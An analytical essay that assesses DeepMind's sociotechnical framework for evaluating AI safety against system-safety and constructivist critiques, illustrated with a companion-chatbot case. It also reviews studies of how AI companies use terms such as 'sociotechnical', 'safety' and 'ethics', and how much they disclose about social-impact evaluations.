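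The paper discusses how developers learn to pass tests, but not how tests redistribute authority. Rob Kling, a computer scientist, used the term "reinforcement politics" for the way groups use a new technology to strengthen power they already have. Companies could do this with an evaluation framework. If governments come to see AI safety as something measured in models and usage records, they will have to rely on the expertise of the companies that hold both, whether or not anyone at DeepMind intended this.

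The last trap, solutionism, is the assumption that a good answer must involve technology. Selbst and colleagues argue that people who improve a system by "starting from the technology and working outwards" never get the chance to ask whether anyone should build it. This criticism fits the framework's three layers well. Selbst and colleagues would ask that question first, and would compare a risk tool with, for example, a policy of releasing people charged with nonviolent crimes.

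DeepMind's researchers accept part of the constructivist position. They want evaluation to begin when a company plans a model, and they suggest trials that compare organisations using an AI system with organisations that don't. Such a trial could show that a hospital is better off without the system, but not whether it should have spent the money on nurses, unless the trial included that option.

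### System safety without the managers

The framework's other main theoretical source is Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control, because accidents also happen when every part works as intended. Older safety methods explain an accident as a chain of broken parts and human errors.

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, analyses a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. After a maintenance stop, operators warmed a reactor with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst inside. It did react, and produced gas. As the liquid level rose, an automatic device closed the outlet to the flare, as designed, trapping the gas. The pressure then rose faster than the relief devices could release it.

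The operators had turned up the heat because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly. A conventional investigation might have stopped there, but Leveson asks why that seemed sensible to them. The control system did not show them how fast the temperature was rising. The catalyst's composition had changed over the years, and nobody had repeated the original safety tests, although similar incidents had occurred at other Shell installations. Managers had left the start-up instructions to operators who lacked the necessary experience, and no safety engineer reviewed the instructions. Government inspectors mainly checked that the company had the right procedures on paper. Leveson treats the managers and inspectors as part of the system that lost control of the hazard.

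Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* sets out a general hierarchical control structure. Legislatures are at the top, followed by regulators, courts, insurers and unions, then company management, then project and operations managers, and finally the operators and automatic controls of the physical process. Each level places limits on the one below and depends on reports from it. Control can fail because nobody is responsible for a limit, an order is unsafe or ignored, or reports are missing or wrong. Such a diagram for an AI laboratory would include the executives who set release dates. The analyst would ask what each executive was responsible for, what they could order, and what they believed about the model when they approved it.

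DeepMind's researchers keep much of this. They stress interactions, early testing, clear responsibilities and a separation between developers and evaluators. Their catalogue of harms precedes any particular test, which roughly follows Leveson's rule that analysts should identify hazards for the whole system before working down to the parts. But they drop the control structure. In their framework, managers and regulators run evaluations or receive the results, while Leveson would examine their decisions as possible causes of harm. Weidinger and colleagues mention organisational governance as something that "broader safety audits" may consider. That division of labour is reasonable if somebody carries out the audits, but it doesn't fit their statement that results from all three layers add up to a "comprehensive evaluation" of a system's safety, which they later qualify by calling evaluation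 incomplete.

They also expect more from assurance than Leveson does. They say that one important purpose of evaluation is to assure the public that a system is safe. Leveson thinks that assurance after the design is finished often becomes a formality, because by then a serious problem would be too expensive to fix. She cites the official report on a British Nimrod aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, which found that the assurance work had aimed to show that the aircraft was safe rather than to find what might be unsafe.

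A long list of checks also does not guarantee that analysts have found the important hazard. At a fertiliser plant, an expert team used HAZOP, an established technique for identifying deviations from normal operation, and recommended 436 actions. The team still missed a requirement to cut off a gas valve, and the omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. Leveson developed a competing method, so she has an interest in how the two compare, and she acknowledges that few rigorous comparisons exist.

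A laboratory could adopt all of system safety without adopting constructivism. Leveson asks stakeholders to name the losses they want to prevent, but largely takes for granted who the stakeholders are. In her book, she does not assume that safety requires government regulation, and she calls it "a much better solution" for company management to take responsibility, because management has direct control. A company could therefore examine its own executives rigorously and still decide by itself which losses matter.

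In *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, Dobbe and Wolters (2024) applied system safety to machine learning at two banks, one that used machine learning to detect financial crime and one that used it for email marketing. They describe automated pipelines that test a new version of a model and put it into service. The new version can pass every technical check and still cause trouble, for example because staff now misread its output. Engineers in other safety-critical fields have a formal procedure for managing such changes, but the pipelines had no equivalent for the people and processes around the model.

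From the research literature, Dobbe and Wolters collected 24 vulnerabilities and sorted them into eight dimensions. Six would fit somewhere in DeepMind's layers:

- bias and error in the model
- misinterpretation of its output
- changes in people's behaviour in response to its predictions
- users' adaptation of the system to unplanned purposes
- change in the surroundings over time
- effects on later decisions and other processes

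The other two fit less easily. Misspecification includes cases where the people involved never agreed on what the system was for, and accountability concerns who has to answer for the results.

Even this study leaves out most of the top of Leveson's hierarchy. Dobbe and Wolters interviewed some people in supervisory roles, but they largely excluded the conditions for effective oversight, management culture and the politics of adopting AI, while acknowledging that these can be pivotal. If academics who openly favour system safety limit their scope this way to keep a project manageable, the same omission in DeepMind's paper is weak evidence of a wish to protect the company.

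Dobbe later reached a much harsher conclusion about the technology. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, he argues that engineers can design safety only into and across whole systems, not into models alone, and that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Weidinger and colleagues also recognise that a general-purpose model has no fixed context in which to judge it. They respond with imagined applications and later monitoring, but do not consider whether this difficulty is an objection to the product itself.

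### How a harm becomes an "impact"

At the systemic impact layer, DeepMind's researchers recommend impact assessments. Before release, assessors can work through guiding questions. Afterwards, they can follow economic indicators, collect incident reports or interview people who see the effects firsthand. In one such study, AI was associated with more negative emotions among low-skilled employees and greater creativity among high-skilled ones. Weidinger and colleagues see the difficulty of establishing causation as the main weakness, because many other things change while a technology spreads. They suggest using natural experiments, such as a sudden policy change that affects who adopts the technology.

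Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) raise a different problem in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*. They studied the history of impact assessment in other fields and concluded that assessors construct "impacts" to identify and address harms. Each field has its own rules about which harms count as impacts, who assesses them, and who can demand a change. An airport, for example, might define the impact of its flights as average noise over 24 hours, while the harm to a resident is being woken at four every morning. Assessors could measure the average accurately, and show through a natural experiment that the flights caused it, without recording that harm.

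Metcalf and colleagues warned that assessors of algorithms might settle on measures that make sense to an organisation but are too distant from the harms people suffer. They recommended keeping measured impacts as close as possible to actual harms, with help from affected communities and several kinds of experts. In their account, people construct measures and relationships of accountability together, since a measure matters only if someone has the authority to act on it. DeepMind's advice to interview different groups would bring an assessor closer to the harm, but it does not give those groups any power to reject the measure.

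### A companion chatbot, studied twice

Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot by monthly subscription and some customers talk to it for hours every night. DeepMind's catalogue covers this under "overreliance", which includes making people emotionally dependent on a model.

An evaluator using the three layers would first define dependence, perhaps as distress when the chatbot is unavailable combined with withdrawal from friends. To test capability, the evaluator would have people pose as lonely users and record how often the model claims to have feelings, begs the user to stay or suggests calling a friend. The evaluator would probably not give the model a psychological test of "empathy", because Weidinger and colleagues doubt that tests made for human minds mean much when given to a machine.

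To study human interaction, researchers could give people versions of the product with more or fewer human-like features and follow them for months, since isolation may appear only after frequent use and between conversations. They could also analyze transcripts, which other researchers have used to study attachment to AI companions. To study systemic impact, they might compare loneliness and demand for counselling in places where such products are more and less popular. This work could identify a harmful feature and give the company good reason to remove it.

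A constructivist would begin with the definition of dependence. Two hours of conversation every night may be a friendship to the customer, an addiction to her sister, a symptom to a psychiatrist and "retention" to the manager responsible for renewals. For someone who is housebound, it may be the main company available. The researcher would interview all these people, along with customers who had tried to cancel, and trace how one group's meaning became the official one. She would also ask who chose the questionnaire, and whether the cut-off for "dependent" changed after someone calculated how many subscribers it would include.

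Revenue also helps explain this, because the company earns more when customers feel they can't do without the chatbot. Its product managers might test several farewell messages and keep the one that brings the most people back the next day. They would be running the same kind of experiment as the evaluator, but they would count a message that makes customers dependent as a success rather than a failure. The company might then add a reminder to take a break, announce that it has dealt with dependence, and keep the message. Selbst and colleagues, following Pinch and Bijker, call this rhetorical closure, in which people declare a problem solved and move on.

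DeepMind's framework could accommodate some of this. It encourages evaluators to seek diverse perspectives when they define a harm, so former customers could help write the questionnaire. At the systemic impact layer, evaluators can ask who captures the value that AI creates, but this treats revenue as a result of the technology rather than one of the forces that shaped it. The definition of overreliance makes the model the cause of dependence, and no layer directs evaluators to examine the manager's bonus. A system-safety analyst would find such causes sooner, by asking whether the evaluation team had the authority to veto the farewell message.

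The constructivist study also has serious weaknesses. It needs access to meetings and internal messages, which the company can refuse, and it may take years. Even then, it would not show how many customers the chatbot had harmed, or whether a different farewell would help. The two approaches would be more useful together. If interviews showed that renewal targets had shaped the farewell message, evaluators could vary both the message and the payment plan in their next experiment, and their explanation of dependence would include the model, the customer and the business.

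### The pragmatist defence

Companies and governments have to make decisions before a study like that is finished. In *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024) defend a position for these decision-makers called "sociotechnical pragmatism", which they place between two simplified narratives. "Dogmatism" holds that better technology will solve society's problems, and "skepticism" concentrates on the unacceptable risks of AI. There is evidence for both. Machine learning has sped up drug and vaccine development. But a health screening algorithm that affected millions of Americans was racially biased, and simulations suggested that correcting it would nearly triple the number of Black patients receiving care for chronic illnesses.

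Their complaint about skepticism applies to some constructivist criticism of laboratories. They argue that skeptics tend to blame technology for evils found in most large organisations, and that their "puritanism" prevents them from comparing imperfect policies or making improvements with incomplete information. A pragmatist would instead combine numbers with qualitative evidence, try out changes in both technology and institutions, and plan how to learn from mistakes and compensate people. DeepMind's framework fits much of this description because it uses mixed methods and repeated testing.

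Selbst and colleagues, however, encourage researchers who cannot work closely with experts in the field to model human behaviour anyway, or at least to state the contextual limits of their results, so they are not skeptics of this sort. Watson and colleagues themselves say that few people fully hold either extreme view. Defending pragmatism therefore does little to answer the criticism that the framework gives affected people no power over its measures.

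Pragmatism even supports that criticism. Watson and colleagues want stakeholders to remain free to decide how much error they will tolerate, and judge that the self-regulation AI developers favour has so far been ineffective. Claims about what is feasible also need scrutiny when the company controls the budget, the deadline and access to the data. In the chatbot case, a pragmatist could run the experiment without waiting for a history of the company, but would let customers and clinicians, rather than the manager responsible for renewals, decide how much dependence is too much.

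## How laboratories and researchers use the word "sociotechnical"

DeepMind's researchers defined "sociotechnical" and cited scholars who had used it before them. Many people use the word without doing either. In 2024, Chen and Metcalf wrote that it might be among the most misunderstood terms in AI policy, and they suspected this was partly because it was becoming more popular.

Chen and Metcalf found that some documents never define "sociotechnical", including the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They excuse the Blueprint because its purpose was probably to promote sociotechnical principles rather than to define the term. Other documents define it as the interaction between technology and society, which Chen and Metcalf call accurate but banal. They also object to people using the word as a synonym for "messy", "ethical" or "good".

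Chen and Metcalf's most serious charge is that some technologists use the word to "wave away" social difficulties that they consider outside an engineer's job. An engineer who calls a problem sociotechnical can leave it to somebody else. That reverses the idea, because engineers are responsible for more if technology and society are inextricable. But Chen and Metcalf qualify the charge with "arguably" and name nobody who does this. They cite Microsoft, OpenAI and Google Research for their milder claim that AI companies often invoke the term. The OpenAI and Microsoft examples are very different.

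### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company gave the team four years and a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. It described the task as "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and invited machine learning experts to apply. A single sentence near the end mentions "related sociotechnical problems", on which OpenAI was consulting interdisciplinary experts so that its technical solutions would "consider broader human and societal concerns".

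The announcement doesn't define the word or give an example of such a problem, so journalists had to guess what it meant. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) explained sociotechnical problems as "issues related to humans and machines working together", which seems closer to the word's use in the coal mine studies than to its use in OpenAI's sentence.

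OpenAI's wording treats the social problems as related to the technical one but separate from it, whereas a constructivist would see them as part of it. The team aimed to make AI "follow human intent", and somebody has to decide whose intent counts when people disagree. According to a footnote, the team would have to convince "the machine learning and safety community" that it had solved the problem. The interdisciplinary experts could advise, but the announcement gave them no say in whether the solution was good enough.

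Still, this only partly supports the charge of dismissing problems. In the same paragraph, OpenAI lists discrimination, economic disruption, disinformation and overreliance as subjects of its existing work, and it begins the announcement by saying that superintelligence will require new institutions for governance. OpenAI assigned the social problems to other people but did not deny that they were its concern. One sentence in what is largely a recruitment notice is also weak evidence about a whole company.

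Chen and Metcalf's Microsoft citation leads to the Social Media Collective, which has a much stronger claim to the word "sociotechnical". The group was a network of social scientists and humanities scholars, mostly at the company's New England laboratory, and Microsoft Research dates it to 2009. It described its subject as the "social, political, and cultural dynamics that shape technologies and their consequences". This is close to the constructivist position, because it makes society one of the causes of a technology as well as the place where its effects appear. According to Microsoft Research's *Social Media Collective*, members also meant to insist that the company take up their questions. The group's founder, danah boyd, co-wrote the paper on the five traps with Selbst and later commented on a draft of Chen and Metcalf's brief.

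The Social Media Collective's careful use of the word did not guarantee the group a future at Microsoft. In one job notice, its researchers remarked that their permanent team had not grown in more than a decade. After advertising for 2026 interns in "sociotechnical systems", the group announced that it was "coming to a close". One long-serving researcher wrote in the group's *Status Update* (2026) of leaving Microsoft that July to start an initiative with community organisations, such as groups of care workers and patient advocates, that want to govern their own data. This does not prove that Microsoft rejected the group's ideas, but it shows that a company can spend well over a decade employing people who use "sociotechnical" in its full sense without committing itself to keeping them.

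### The research literature

Researchers are not much more consistent than companies in how they use the word. Watson and colleagues reject a faith in technical solutions that they call "sociotechnical dogmatism." Yet Chen and Metcalf report that other writers use "sociotechnical" to mean the opposite of that faith.

*Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026), a recent proposal for making AI evaluations easier to compare, borrows a definition that simply adds "socio", meaning people and society, to "technical", meaning machines and technology. It then recommends human-centred design, in which developers involve users and test products with them. More testing with users would improve many evaluations, but such a loose definition makes it easy to reduce "society" to "users" and overlook employers, regulators and the developer.

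Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Sydney, complains that engineers who turn to philosophy sometimes borrow its concepts without their context. The results include "sociotechnical theories misapplied, or ethical categories flattened into engineering checklists". Johnson had spent a year as an intern in Google Research's ethical AI team and so has seen a laboratory from the inside, but the complaint is an observation that doesn't establish how often this happens.

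*The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance* (Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues, 2025), a literature review by researchers at two Dutch universities, is the most ambitious attempt to document the confusion over the term. The researchers searched three academic databases in October 2024 for work that mentioned both AI and "sociotechnical", with or without the hyphen, and found 1,525 articles. For each article that passed screening, they planned to record how its authors understand the term, what they include in the system, and whether the idea affects their methods. The paper, written for a workshop in April 2025, presents early findings on the first question and distinguishes three "modes of engagement".

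In the instrumental mode, people adopt sociotechnical language to make a technical product more marketable, more legitimate or easier to defend to a regulator. They address only the social factors that fit their existing way of working. The typical result is a "sociotechnical checklist", which breaks interrelated causes into separate items that a team can tick off, often late in development. For example, a team might correct a biased model statistically without asking what produced the biased data. Mehrotra and colleagues also place many corporate ethics principles in this category, because the principles acknowledge social concerns without creating any means of acting on them. They think the European Union's AI Act has unintentionally encouraged this kind of compliance. They do not assume bad faith, and attribute some instrumental use to "sociotechnical naïveté", a sincere but limited grasp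 of how closely the social and the technical are connected.

The implementation-oriented mode is a more serious attempt to change how people build and use AI. Researchers may involve affected people in design, audit a system where it is used, or document it more fully. Mehrotra and colleagues cite, among other works, the proposal for model cards, which are short standard descriptions of a model's intended uses and limits. That proposal came largely from researchers at Google, so the category includes work by companies. The work is difficult because abstract theories are hard to turn into methods, standard procedures may not suit particular places, and organisations resist changing their habits.

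Writers in the critical mode use the concept to question AI development itself. They ask whose knowledge counts, whose interests a system serves, and who supplies the labour and natural resources. Mehrotra and colleagues consider this a necessary counterweight to the other approaches, but warn that these writers can end up addressing only one another, too far from technical detail to recommend action.

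They conclude that the terminology has become "simultaneously ubiquitous and hollow". That may be right, but their evidence does not establish it. The figure of 1,525 is the number of search results before screening, and they were still working through these in batches of 100. They do not report how many articles fall into each mode, or how use of the word has changed from year to year. To support the accusation that companies whitewash their systems, they cite an online article by Roel Dobbe, who co-wrote the review.

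The review's selection rules also mean that, even when complete, it could not show how often "sociotechnical" is used with little meaning. It covers only peer-reviewed publications in English, which excludes company announcements such as OpenAI's. It also leaves out articles that use the word merely as a descriptive adjective, and so omits the emptiest uses. These rules make sense for a study of how scholars develop a concept.

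By February 2026, the complaint about the buzzword was itself being used for promotion. Dutch and Indian researchers held a session on the "sociotechnical turn" at a summit in New Delhi, and the published summary repeats the warning about fragmented meanings almost word for word. According to ICAI's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), the event was also a "flagship demonstration" of the Dutch commitment to inclusive AI governance, and speakers presented ICAI, a Dutch consortium of 59 laboratories and units, as a blueprint for others.

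### "Safety" and "ethics" in company documents

Two studies from 2026 examined companies' own publications more systematically, though neither tracked the word "sociotechnical". For *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) collected 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each site for "safety" and six related words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and worked from the top 25 results. Two of them independently marked up samples and compared the results to develop a coding scheme, and one then coded the whole set. They used critical discourse analysis, which examines how texts establish authority and what they leave out.

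De and colleagues found that the companies wrote a great deal about responsibility and divided it among many parties. Developers would test their models, users would follow the rules and report problems, and governments would provide guidance. The documents were vague about accountability, which De and colleagues define as the obligation to explain and justify harm that has occurred, and did not make clear who would face consequences. Google advised governments to be cautious about new liability rules for AI, and to change the general framework only after thorough research had shown that existing law had failed.

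The documents also contained many invitations to participate. OpenAI wrote that everyone affected by AI should have "a significant say" in its development, Anthropic welcomed collaboration, and Google described learning from users and affected communities. But in De and colleagues' reading, the companies kept the power to set priorities, and Anthropic asked for regulation to be "as surgical as possible". De and colleagues warn of "co-optation and symbolic participation", which is close to what Selznick called formal co-optation.

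One of the OpenAI passages that De and colleagues quote comes close to the argument from science studies. The company wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a product. However, OpenAI concluded that it should release its systems gradually and learn from what happened. This policy is defensible, and DeepMind's framework also calls for monitoring after release. But De and colleagues point out that stressing unpredictability gives companies leeway when something goes wrong. A laboratory can accept that tests miss context and treat this as a reason to release a product, without giving anyone else a say in the decision.

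De and colleagues began with a broad idea of safety that included inclusion, equitable access and accountability, so they were likely to find company documents lacking. Most of their quotations from Google come from just two documents. They show that companies invite participation while trying to limit regulation, but they cannot show from these texts that the participation was merely symbolic, because that would require knowing what the companies did with the advice they received.

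Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted mentions of ethics, risk and safety in 424 articles that OpenAI had published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 of the articles (3.8 percent) contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. In 2024, the peak year for all three terms, there were 7 mentions of ethics, 386 of risk and 687 of safety. The article with the most mentions of ethics announced that OpenAI had appointed a chief compliance officer, and the word appeared only in the officer's previous job title at Uber. OpenAI had tagged 52 of its research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them used the word "ethics" in the text.

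OpenAI's researchers used the vocabulary more often when they wrote for other researchers. Of 180 publications, 31 (17.2 percent) contained it. Two of the three that used it most had co-authors from outside the company. Wilfley and colleagues suggest that academic partners give a company's researchers stronger reasons to discuss ethics explicitly. If so, a company's vocabulary depends partly on its audience, and someone who read only its website would get a misleading picture of what its researchers discuss.

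Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI engages in "ethics washing", which means invoking ethics to protect a reputation without accepting any real constraint. Their word counts don't support this well, since a company can't do much to protect its reputation with a word it hardly ever uses. They have better support for their claim that "safety" became the heading under which OpenAI discussed most other concerns. Even so, an article on child safety can deal with an ethical question without calling it one, and raw counts go up when a company publishes more. Counts can also mislead when a word has a technical meaning, as "policy" does in reinforcement learning, where it is the rule by which a program chooses its actions. The word appeared 143 times in OpenAI's web articles in 2017, long before the company wrote much about regulation.

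### What the language can show

Studies like these are good evidence of how a company presents itself, including what it promises in public, whom it holds responsible and which subjects it avoids. This matters because, as De and colleagues note, journalists, policymakers and users may treat company documents as authoritative. But neither study involved observing anyone evaluate a model. A laboratory could put "sociotechnical" in every report while testing its models in isolation, or it could study users and institutions carefully without using the word. Published language gives some indication of whether a company treats context as part of its explanations, but very little indication of whether an evaluation changed a decision. De and colleagues recommend ethnographic research with developers inside the companies.

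Loose language may also be useful. People from different fields can cooperate around a shared term without agreeing on its meaning, as Star and Griesemer's concept of boundary objects suggests, and Mehrotra and colleagues accept that the variety of meanings is "intellectually rich". There are signs of such exchange between DeepMind and its critics. Laura Weidinger, the lead author of the 2023 framework, commented on a draft of Chen and Metcalf's brief. Chen and Metcalf cite the framework as an example of how responsible-AI teams use the term, and do not accuse it of dismissing anything.

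A vague word is less useful to people who write rules. During negotiations over the EU's AI Act, European Parliament committees proposed that standards for AI take into account its "democratic and sociotechnical aspects". The proposal failed, and the final text refers to technical standards. Chen and Metcalf do not claim that vagueness was the reason, but an auditor could not have checked a system for "sociotechnical aspects" unless somebody had first defined them.

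DeepMind's researchers explained what they meant by "sociotechnical" in enough detail for others to use or criticise. Mehrotra and colleagues do not classify the framework, but by their descriptions it belongs mainly in the implementation-oriented mode. It turns a theoretical claim into a procedure, and the researchers struggle to reconcile standard tests with particular settings, a tension Mehrotra and colleagues consider typical of such work. The framework includes studies of users and society, which makes it more than a technical test with an added checklist. It is not critical in Mehrotra and colleagues' sense, because it leaves the developer's incentives and power largely unexamined.

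This classification is provisional because work in the implementation-oriented mode is supposed to change how people develop and deploy AI, and a proposal alone is not evidence that it has done so. A developer could also use the framework instrumentally, whatever its intended purpose, by running only the capability tests and citing the framework to show that its evaluation was sociotechnical.

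## Counts of what developers evaluate and disclose

DeepMind's researchers published their three-layer framework with a survey of existing evaluations, which provides a baseline for 2023. A later count of the same kind could show whether practice then moved towards the two outer layers, which cover users and society. The largest later study examines what companies disclose much more thoroughly, but it leaves out both of those layers.

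### The baseline of October 2023

Weidinger and colleagues collected every evaluation that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. A paper or online report qualified if it tested a generative AI system through a set of prompts with a metric, a red-teaming exercise or a user study. The researchers coded each evaluation by the type of output it assessed, the area of harm and the layer. Weidinger and Isaac report that 85.6 percent fell in the capability layer, 9.1 percent in human interaction and 5.3 percent in systemic impact.

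Three-quarters of the evaluations in the survey tested text. Only four tested audio and none tested video, although convincing generators of speech and music already existed. Of its 83 evaluations of representation harms, such as stereotyping, 60 covered only text. About one in six measured how binary gender was associated with occupation. Several benchmarks of "discriminatory bias" considered only binary gender or skin colour and left out age, disability, religion, nationality and social class.

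These percentages describe published methods, whoever devised them, and don't measure how much work companies put into each layer. A benchmark that a developer runs every week counts once, as does a two-year study of a hospital. The collection method may also have favoured benchmarks, since AI researchers probably know that literature better than they know ethnography. But the overall pattern would change only if the team had missed a great many studies of people and institutions.

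For the peer-reviewed version, Rauh and colleagues used a systematic search instead of relying on personal knowledge. They searched academic databases and policy organisations' websites, read the documentation of major models, followed citations and invited submissions through a public form. They found more than 200 evaluations published in English between January 2018 and 15 December 2023. Of these, 95 covered representation and toxicity harms, and 23 percent of those measured the link between gender and occupation. They also recorded the type of output each evaluation tested and, separately, the types the model could produce, because developers can run a text-only test on a model that also makes images.

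Rauh and colleagues show the split by layer in a chart and give no new percentages, but capability evaluations still dominated. Studies of users or society were more common for socioeconomic harms, environmental harms, and threats to human autonomy than for other risks. Rauh and colleagues blame the imbalance partly on habit, since AI practitioners know and prefer automated benchmarks. Limited access also contributes, because outsiders can send prompts to a commercial model but usually can't inspect its training data or filters. The researchers thought other disciplines had already developed the methods needed for the outer layers.

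The systematic search moved the cut-off date by only two months, so both versions describe the field when the framework was new. Neither can show whether the framework changed anything.

### What developers disclose

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines what developers and outsiders report about particular models. It covers 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 sources from after release. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties. The rest came from developers, some of whom had also tested other companies' models.

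The researchers scored each of seven subjects from 0 to 3. A report that did not mention an evaluation received 0, and a vague statement such as "We check for X" received 1. A concrete result with little explanation of the method received 2. A score of 3 required enough detail for readers to understand how the developer had done the test and what the result meant. Scoring was more lenient for environmental and financial costs, where a report received 1 for technical details, such as the type of chip, from which a reader might estimate the cost. Sixteen volunteers did the scoring. When two of them independently scored the same item, they gave the same score 85 percent of the time.

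| Subject | Average score of companies' release reports | Share of all release reports with nothing | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and representational harm | 0.76 | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 0.97 | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.70 | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 0.59 | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 0.30 | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 0.51 | 54% | 164 |
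| Data and content moderation labour | 0.13 | 92% | 0 |

Sensitive content, which includes hate speech and violence, received the most attention from both developers and outsiders. The least attention went to labour, which covers the pay and conditions of the people who label training data and review harmful material.

Overall, first-party reporting averaged 0.77 and third-party reporting 2.64. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counts a developer's silence on a subject as 0 but includes an outside study only for the subjects it examined. Reuel and colleagues also found many of the outside studies by searching for those subjects, and kept only peer-reviewed papers from that search. Two-thirds of release reports contained nothing on bias, so the remaining third must have averaged about 2 to produce the overall figure. Developers who addressed bias usually gave a concrete result.

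Google had the highest average of any developer, 1.30 across 15 releases, and scored 2.0 for both bias and sensitive content. Meta averaged 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Three releases from xAI scored 0 on everything. Google's lead fits the idea that research on evaluation influenced its reporting, but a large company with a long record of publishing might have scored well anyway.

Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting has declined, especially on bias and environmental impact. The decline is clearer for environmental impact, where the average score was between 1.4 and 2.3 in the last three quarters of 2022, between 0.4 and 0.8 throughout 2023 and 2024, and below 0.3 in the first three quarters of 2025. Only a few models came out in each of the early quarters, so some of the fall may reflect which developers released models in a given quarter. But the researchers also found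 declines within individual companies. Meta reported on bias in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent model.

The trend for bias in general is less certain. The average dropped to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third, the last quarter in the data and the highest level since early 2023. The average across all seven subjects also more than doubled over the same period, from 0.28 to 0.66. Eleven models are too few to establish that the decline has reversed.

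Developers disclose some information late. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report and published fairness results a year and a half later. Environmental figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large also appeared well after release. Reuel and colleagues found these later reports more thorough, but many customers had already chosen a model by then.

### Why developers leave things out

To find out why reporting was so sparse, the researchers conducted interviews in September and October 2025 with ten people who worked on models or evaluations. One company employee said evaluations often happened only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said bias received reasonable consideration but was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another employee called environmental issues "a touchy subject" and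 said companies reported nothing because they did not want to look bad.

Commercial risk also helps explain why sensitive content gets so much attention. A university researcher said that companies worry about their reputations and that corporate risk management already covers toxic output. A model that insults a customer can embarrass its developer within hours. Bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to reputation, since a model that works slightly worse for speakers of one dialect may never attract publicity.

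Other obstacles were practical. Interviewees said that good methods did not exist for most of the seven subjects, designing them took a lot of time, and some organisations had no staff for it. Carbon emissions depend on where a data centre gets its electricity, and some computing providers will not reveal even its postcode. Reuel and colleagues accept that privacy and labour are hard to evaluate. They don't accept this excuse for environmental costs, because developers used to report them, and academic and non-profit developers still gave more detail than companies did.

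The interviews suggest motives but can't show how common they are. Only five of the ten interviewees worked for companies, and the researchers recruited through their own contacts and then through the interviewees' contacts. Under the interview guide, interviewers were also to show participants charts of the reporting trends before asking for an explanation. The answers are therefore informed interpretations of the decline and don't independently confirm it. Even so, an employee who admits to downplaying bias for political reasons is describing how a company chooses what to disclose, which a model's test scores can't show.

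### Why the two counts do not make a trend

The surveys measure different things, so together they don't show that laboratories ignored the framework. DeepMind's team counted evaluation methods that anyone had published and found 85.6 percent at the capability layer in 2023. Reuel and colleagues scored how much detail reports gave about individual models and found that disclosure had fallen by 2025. A single new benchmark would add one item to the first count, but if 20 developers reported results from it, 20 scores in the second would rise.

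Reuel and colleagues also excluded what they call people- and society-level evaluation, which covers effects such as changes in trust, inequality and concentration of authority. A company could have published a large study of its users' emotional dependence without gaining a point. The researchers argue that such effects depend on how someone deploys a model, and that the developer of a general-purpose model often knows too little about its uses to evaluate them. DeepMind's framework divides responsibility on similar grounds, but this argument is less persuasive for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which run popular products on their own models.

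The two surveys also use different categories. Reuel and colleagues treat labour and environmental issues as "base-level", meaning that a developer can assess them before deployment. DeepMind's framework divides them among its three layers, placing energy use under capability, harm to annotators under human interaction, and a data centre's effect on the local water supply under systemic impact. A study of annotators' wellbeing would therefore count as context under DeepMind's framework and as a property of the base model under Reuel and colleagues' scheme.

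Reuel and colleagues considered using DeepMind's list of harms and rejected it as "too narrowly scoped to only model behaviors". However, the list includes environmental damage, the exploitation of annotators, precarious work and the replacement of artists' work with synthetic material, none of which is a model behaviour. It also covers every one of the seven subjects that Reuel and colleagues chose except financial cost. Their description would fit the evaluations that DeepMind found in its survey much better than the harms on its list.

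### The outer layers in recent model documents

The documents that companies publish with new models offer more recent evidence. Much of what they report is capability in the ordinary sense. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* describes benchmarks of reasoning, tool use and multilingual performance. The launch page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built from freelance projects. An economist could use that score to forecast effects on freelancers, but it measures what the model can do, not whether anyone has lost work.

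Some tests take more account of context. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests drawn from real use of its products, including cases where the request is not explicitly harmful but the wider situation makes it dangerous. It also checked whether the model applied suitable limits for users under 18. Using real requests addresses a common weakness of benchmarks, whose designers have to imagine what people will ask. But the score still depends only on the model's answer, not on what the user did next. DeepMind's researchers would probably place such a test in the capability layer, near its boundary with human interaction.

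Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released in two forms. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic thus recognises that risk depends partly on who has access, and that a score for the model alone would not establish whether either product was safe, though the company still decides which safeguards to apply.

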